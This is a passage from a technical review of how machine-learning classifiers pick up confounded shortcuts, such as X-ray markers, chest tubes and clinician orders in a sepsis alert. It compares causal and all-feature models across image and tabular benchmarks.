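but here the source determines the label completely. Positivity fails, so neither reweighting nor balancing can separate the disease from the source.

Networks trained on these data did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the Spanish X-rays. The images from papers probably showed more visible disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. The team therefore relabelled the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to have caused it.

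To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made heat maps, which highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the images as well as the lungs. Heat maps can highlight a feature that a network ignores, as Clark and colleagues showed with watermarks, so the edits that followed are better evidence. The researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive image and a negative one:

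- In the negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold.
- In the positive image, they fell by a factor of about 280.

Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. The random patches only partly control for the possibility that any unnatural edit would disturb the network, because a patch of lung pasted elsewhere is a different disturbance from a misplaced shoulder. Unlike the other methods, these edits directly test the arrow from marker to prediction. But each edit covers one feature that somebody thought to change, and the published figures come from single images or pairs. They show that the networks can respond strongly to these markers, but not how often the markers decide a diagnosis.

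#### Shortcuts that work everywhere

The networks' remaining performance in Valencia may not have come from the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in patient positioning between positive and negative images in the Spanish data. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. The shoulder edit supports this for positioning. For sex and beam direction, there is evidence only that networks can recognise them in the images, so the size of that minority remains uncertain.

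Training on the Spanish data alone did not solve the problem. Its positive and negative images came from the same region but from different sets of hospitals and different periods, and networks trained on them also did much worse on the other dataset.

Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that tests at other hospitals would not reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled with the condition show a tube. The path Y → tube → Ŷ is a directed path, not a backdoor path, and it exists wherever doctors treat the condition this way. A classifier that relies on tubes could therefore score well at every hospital and still miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated. Exposing the shortcut requires a test set of untreated patients.

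### A sepsis alert in clinical use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, includes a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop it. The confounder that auditors suspect is the doctor's own suspicion. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record that the model reads. The standard research definition of sepsis also requires them, as in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), which counted patients as septic only if someone had ordered a culture and an antibiotic. So there are two arrows out of suspicion:

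```
sepsis → vital signs → Ŷ,   sepsis → suspicion
suspicion → Y,              suspicion → orders → Ŷ

backdoor path:   Y ← suspicion → orders → Ŷ
```

An audit can block this path by using only data from before the doctor acted. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, in 63% with only data from before doctors suspected sepsis, and in 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. It concludes that the model had learned doctors' suspicion rather than physiology. This is plausible but does not follow from the figures alone, because patients are also less ill earlier, so a model that used only vital signs would get worse too. Deleting the orders from the record while leaving the vital signs unchanged would separate the two explanations.

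The first version gave little warning. In the 2024 study of 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median lead time was zero minutes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), each hospital trains this version on its own patients, and its inputs still include medications and procedures, so the backdoor path remains. Yet *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that the path had only a small effect at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers measured the model against the moment doctors recognised sepsis, marked by orders for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.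 The model's median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

The favourable scores depend partly on how researchers count predictions. The model updates its prediction throughout a hospital stay, and the usual method keeps only the highest one before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with one that counts every prediction, using 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 with the usual method and 0.62 when every prediction counted, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%. Counting every prediction is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert at a given moment.

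Cutting off the data before the first order leaves the arrow from suspicion to the sepsis label in place. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis no doctor suspected, there is no culture order, so the label's definition classes the patient as healthy and the audit records a false alarm. Researchers could count such cases only by reviewing the records without relying on what the doctors ordered.

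## Comparisons across many datasets

Because an audit covers only one classifier and a planted-marker experiment only one kind of marker, researchers have compared methods across collections of natural datasets to find out whether removing confounded features helps in general. In most of these comparisons, models that used all available features did at least as well in new settings as models built to ignore unstable ones.

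### Image benchmarks

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty algorithms that learn from several environments to predict in another. Their results were hard to compare because each paper used its own networks, data and tuning. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran the same tests on nine methods, including ordinary training, group-robust training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), using seven image datasets. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the others, tried 20 hyperparameter settings per method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

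No method reliably beat ordinary training. On four of the datasets, their version of ordinary training also had higher average accuracy than the best published results they had found:

| Dataset | Earlier published result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Part of this advantage came from a larger network than most earlier work used, so the table does not show that the other methods were useless. The comparison in which every method used the same network is better evidence against them.

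Tuning is one reason ordinary training is hard to beat. Most methods add a penalty, and researchers have to choose its strength without data from the new environment. They usually pick whatever scores best on held-out cases from the training environments. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that follows colour scores higher on such cases than one that follows shape, so this rule would choose a penalty too weak to stop the classifier from using colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

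They also note that the environments in Colored MNIST differ in how the image relates to the label, while those in the other six datasets differ in what the images look like and probably not in which label is right. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theoretical guarantees assume many or very diverse environments. With only a few, nobody can check whether the features that a method treats as stable are stable, and a penalty may discard information that the new environment requires. Methods that combine several networks, or average the weights of one network at several points in training, do beat ordinary training by a clear margin. Vuong and colleagues attribute this to these methods keeping more of the useful information.

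### Sixteen tabular tasks

The columns of a survey or a hospital database have names, so people can judge which of them cause the label. Nastl and Hardt did this for 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether a person has diabetes, receives food stamps or will return to hospital. After consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, they defined three groups of features:

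- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the label even if the label may also affect them.
- **Anti-causal:** the label almost certainly affects the feature, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes have reason to eat differently and insulin can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The strict definition leaves few features in some tasks:

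| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| College Scorecard | 118 | 34 | 11 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The researchers trained tree ensembles, neural networks and other models on each group, and chose among them by accuracy in the training environments. The main results are based on 42,000 models.

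In all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy, or were within sampling error of it, both inside and outside the training environments. Models using the arguably causal features also did better than those using the causal features in all 16 tasks and in both settings, again up to sampling error.

In seven of the 16 tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy in a new environment than models using causal features. One might expect the opposite, even if causal features start from a lower accuracy. The drop in accuracy was clearly smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the majority label for everyone. In seven tasks, models based on causal features did little more than predict the majority label.

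Anti-causal features were available in five tasks. Used alone, they were no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly outside them. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy outside the training environments in all five tasks. Nastl and Hardt found this astonishing. It can happen because a feature affects accuracy only when it changes a prediction. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and each of two independent signs multiplies the odds by 4. One sign raises the probability to 31%, so the prediction is still "healthy". Both signs raise it to 64%, so the prediction changes.

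IRM, variance risk extrapolation (VREx) and three related methods did not improve on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough environments to run them. Algorithms for inferring causes from data also did poorly. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but the causation probably runs the other way.

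#### Checking the sorting

The judgements behind the groups could be wrong, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to test them. They removed each causal feature in turn, added each remaining feature to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. The only subsets that clearly outperformed the full set were in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill must affect the answer, so the exception supports dropping a cause rather than keeping only causes.

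These checks cover mistakes about individual features, but not causes that nobody recorded. Nastl and Hardt's own explanation is similar. They accept the proof that causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case error, but doubt that data like these meet its assumptions, because the recorded features may omit some causes of the label and social mechanisms often change from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

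They conclude that proponents of causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed, and suggest tasks to try, such as predicting deaths in hospital before and after a change in the hospital's information system.

They also offer a simple reason why ordinary training might transfer. If every environment is a reweighted version of the others, with no case getting zero weight, the classifier with the lowest error in one has the lowest error in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, because the probability of a positive label given the features then stays the same. It can fail if the weights also depend on the label. For example, the hospital data with 90% agreement between tag and label is a reweighted version of the data with 10% agreement, but the best classifiers for the two give opposite answers. Reweighting therefore explains good transfer only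 where confounded associations stay roughly the same.

### Hidden confounders as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues argue that such associations often do change, and that this is why extra features help. If a hidden confounder becomes more common, even a model that uses only the label's measured causes is not stable. Other features that depend on the confounder can then act as proxies for it. In the food stamps task, a state's economic policies might affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

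They compared the feature groups on eight of the datasets. XGBoost is a widely used tree ensemble.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group-robust training | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The figures are average accuracies outside the training environments. Each averages the results of five random settings instead of using a tuned one, which may understate the accuracy of IRM and VREx, since both depend on the strength of a penalty.

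XGBoost gained 6.8 points from adding the arguably causal features and only 0.3 from adding the rest. Three of the five methods did slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal ones. The features that helped most were therefore plausible causes of the label. Causes missing from the causal group could explain this at least as well as non-causal features standing in for a hidden confounder.

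#### The decomposition

To explain the pattern, Reddy and colleagues split up the information that a model's predictions carry about the label. Information here is measured in bits, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. In plain terms:

```
information in the predictions
  =  information the features give within each environment
   + information that differences between environments add
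   − information in the features that the predictions fail to use
```

The second term raised the score of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network when they pooled the hospitals' data. To calculate this term, Reddy and colleagues add how much the features and the label each vary between environments, subtract how much each varies between environments given the other, and halve the result. The equation is exact for any data.

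They then claim that the second term is zero when a hidden confounder's distribution varies between environments and the causal arrow between features and label runs in only one direction. In that case, a model should focus on the relationships within each environment. They argue that when the features cause the label, the label is a collider, so holding it fixed must strengthen the association between features and environment. But the label also carries information about the confounder, which weakens the association.

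The claim is false in general, because the second effect can be larger, as a small example shows. Take two environments of equal size. A hidden confounder matches the environment in 90% of cases, and the feature and the label each match the confounder in 90%, independently of each other. The feature then gives 0.32 bits about the label in the pooled data and 0.09 within each environment, so the differences between environments add 0.23 bits. The example has no arrow from feature to label, but a weak one would barely change these numbers.

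A proxy adds information if it helps predict the label beyond what the other features provide, whatever the causal graph. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations with a known hidden confounder, adding proxies reduced the error. But information measured over one set of environments does not guarantee accuracy in a new one, where the proxy may relate to the confounder differently.

#### Does every kind of shift imply a hidden confounder?

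Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of shift in the eight real datasets: in the features, in the label, in the features given the label, and in the label given the features. They found all four in every dataset and took this as an indication of hidden confounding.

A change in a hidden confounder can produce all four shifts, but so can other changes. Suppose 30% of households in one state have low incomes and 60% in another. Half of the low-income households in the first state receive food stamps, against 80% in the second because its rules are more generous, and 10% of other households receive them in both. Then

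- low incomes are more common in the second state
- 52% of its households receive food stamps, against 22%
- 92% of its recipients have low incomes, against 68%
- a low-income household there is more likely to receive them.

All four shifts occur even though, within each state, no hidden variable affects both income and receipt. The remedy also differs, because household features provide no information about a statewide rule except by identifying the state.

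Seven of the eight estimates of the shift in the label given the features are also too large. They lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but nothing can carry more than one bit of information about a yes-or-no label. In addition, the shift in the features minus the shift in the features given the label must equal the shift in the label minus the shift in the label given the features. For hospital readmission, the two sides are −0.01 and −1.96, so at least one of the four estimates must be badly wrong. These figures therefore do not establish how much the relationship between features and label changed.

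Hidden confounders may still be common in data of this kind, since a survey probably doesn't record every common cause of income and benefits. Stronger evidence would come from measuring a suspected confounder, such as a state's policies, and checking whether adjusting for it makes the relationship between features and label the same in every state.

### Are the benchmarks testing the right thing?

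Another reply is that the benchmarks seldom contain the problem that causal methods were designed to solve. Across many models, higher accuracy inside the training environments commonly goes with higher accuracy outside. If models were gaining accuracy from a marker whose link to the label then broke, the models that did better inside should do worse outside. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a marker, and proves that the common pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it audits still show the pattern. The paper recommends building tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives chest tubes on X-rays of collapsed lungs as an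 example of a marker that most current benchmarks do not test for.

This is a good objection to concluding from such benchmarks that a method cannot ignore a marker, but it has less force against Nastl and Hardt's practical advice. If someone wants to know whether a model trained in some US states will work in others, a dataset that compares states is the right test, even if no marker reverses in it. Selecting only the datasets where ordinary training fails would also make causal methods look more useful than they are in typical applications.

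An average can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched standard test sets for groups of cases on which models that were better in training did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will always find some cases, because better models make a few mistakes that worse ones avoid, but these groups were large and the cases in each had something meaningful in common. Overall accuracy can therefore rise while a model gets worse for an identifiable group of patients or photographs.

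### Gains from causal guidance

Several papers from 2026 do report better results from using causal information. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) automates the construction of new features, such as products or logarithms of existing columns. An algorithm first infers a causal graph from the training data and sorts the features into direct causes of the label, indirect causes and the rest. Three learning agents then choose which groups to combine and how, and they receive a larger reward for using likely causes.

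The method did better than other ways of constructing features on 14 of 15 datasets. The margins ranged from 0.001 on a task about employees at Amazon to 0.06 on white wine quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers grouped features by correlation instead of by the inferred graph, performance fell by 8% on white wine and 3% on house prices.

Malarkkan and colleagues also tested the method on census data under three shifts, from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. It kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. A similar method without causal guidance did worse than the raw features in two of the three shifts.

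These results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's, because CAFE keeps the non-causal features and only gives preference to the causal ones. It was compared with other feature-building methods, but nobody tested it with causal features alone. The share of performance kept is also an incomplete measure, since a model that always predicts the majority label may lose little. The graph is uncertain too, because the algorithm that infers it assumes linear relationships and no hidden confounders. Reddy and colleagues dispute the second assumption.

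*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) reports better predictions in new environments on real tabular data after dropping some features. Its method chooses features that give a low average error and similar errors across environments, so it would keep a proxy that helps everywhere. For images, *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, 2026) reports gains from scoring parts of a network's representation by whether they are necessary and sufficient for the prediction. Cheng and Li argue that a feature can be the same in every environment and still be useless for predicting the label. Both papers use causal ideas to choose among informative features, but neither shows that restricting a model to known causes helps.

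### Why planted and natural results differ

The size of the shift explains part of the difference. On Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses, accuracy with ordinary training fell from 87.4% to 17.1%. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reran this with 5,000 images per environment and reported 27.2%. Across Reddy and colleagues' eight natural datasets, XGBoost fell from 85.2% to 77.0% with all features and from 81.2% to 69.9% with causal features. The associations that the full model used must have weakened much less than the one between colour and label.

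Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, calculate how large a shift has to be in an example with two causes of the label and two symptoms. Every noise term has variance 1. In the new setting, the average of both causes and of one symptom moves by t, while the mechanism behind the other symptom stays the same. The average squared errors are

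```
all four features:                   1/3 + t²/9
two causes:                          1
two causes and the stable symptom:   1/2
```

Using all the features is best until t reaches about 1.2, and is better than using the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4, which is more than twice the standard deviation of the noise. Beyond that, its error grows without limit. Keeping the stable symptom gives most of the benefit at any t, but requires knowing which symptom is stable.

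A few labelled cases from the new setting can help in choosing between two candidate predictors. Kostin and colleagues proved that the number needed is inversely proportional to the difference in the predictors' errors, and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. A large shift makes this difference large, so a handful of cases is enough to detect it. A small shift requires more cases, but choosing the wrong predictor then adds less error.

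Missing causes also explain part of the difference. In Colored MNIST, the image still shows the digit after the colour is removed. A hospital database does not contain everything that determines whether a patient dies, and five causal features out of 7,491 carry little information about that outcome. Removing the other features therefore removes much of the signal along with any markers.

Finally, recorded causes are noisy. Suppose the true cause T has variance 1 and the label is T plus independent noise of variance 1. A survey records T with an independent error of variance 1. A second feature, which has no effect on the label, also equals T plus independent noise of variance 1. The average squared error is 1.50 using the recorded cause alone and 1.33 using both features. If the average of T rises by 2 in a new environment, the errors of the same models become 2.50 and 1.78, so the second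 feature helps more after the shift than before. Here T is an unmeasured common cause of the label and both features, so Reddy and colleagues' explanation can be right because of measurement error, even when the survey asked about the correct cause. Planted experiments rarely include this problem, because the researchers draw the signal themselves and every image shows it.
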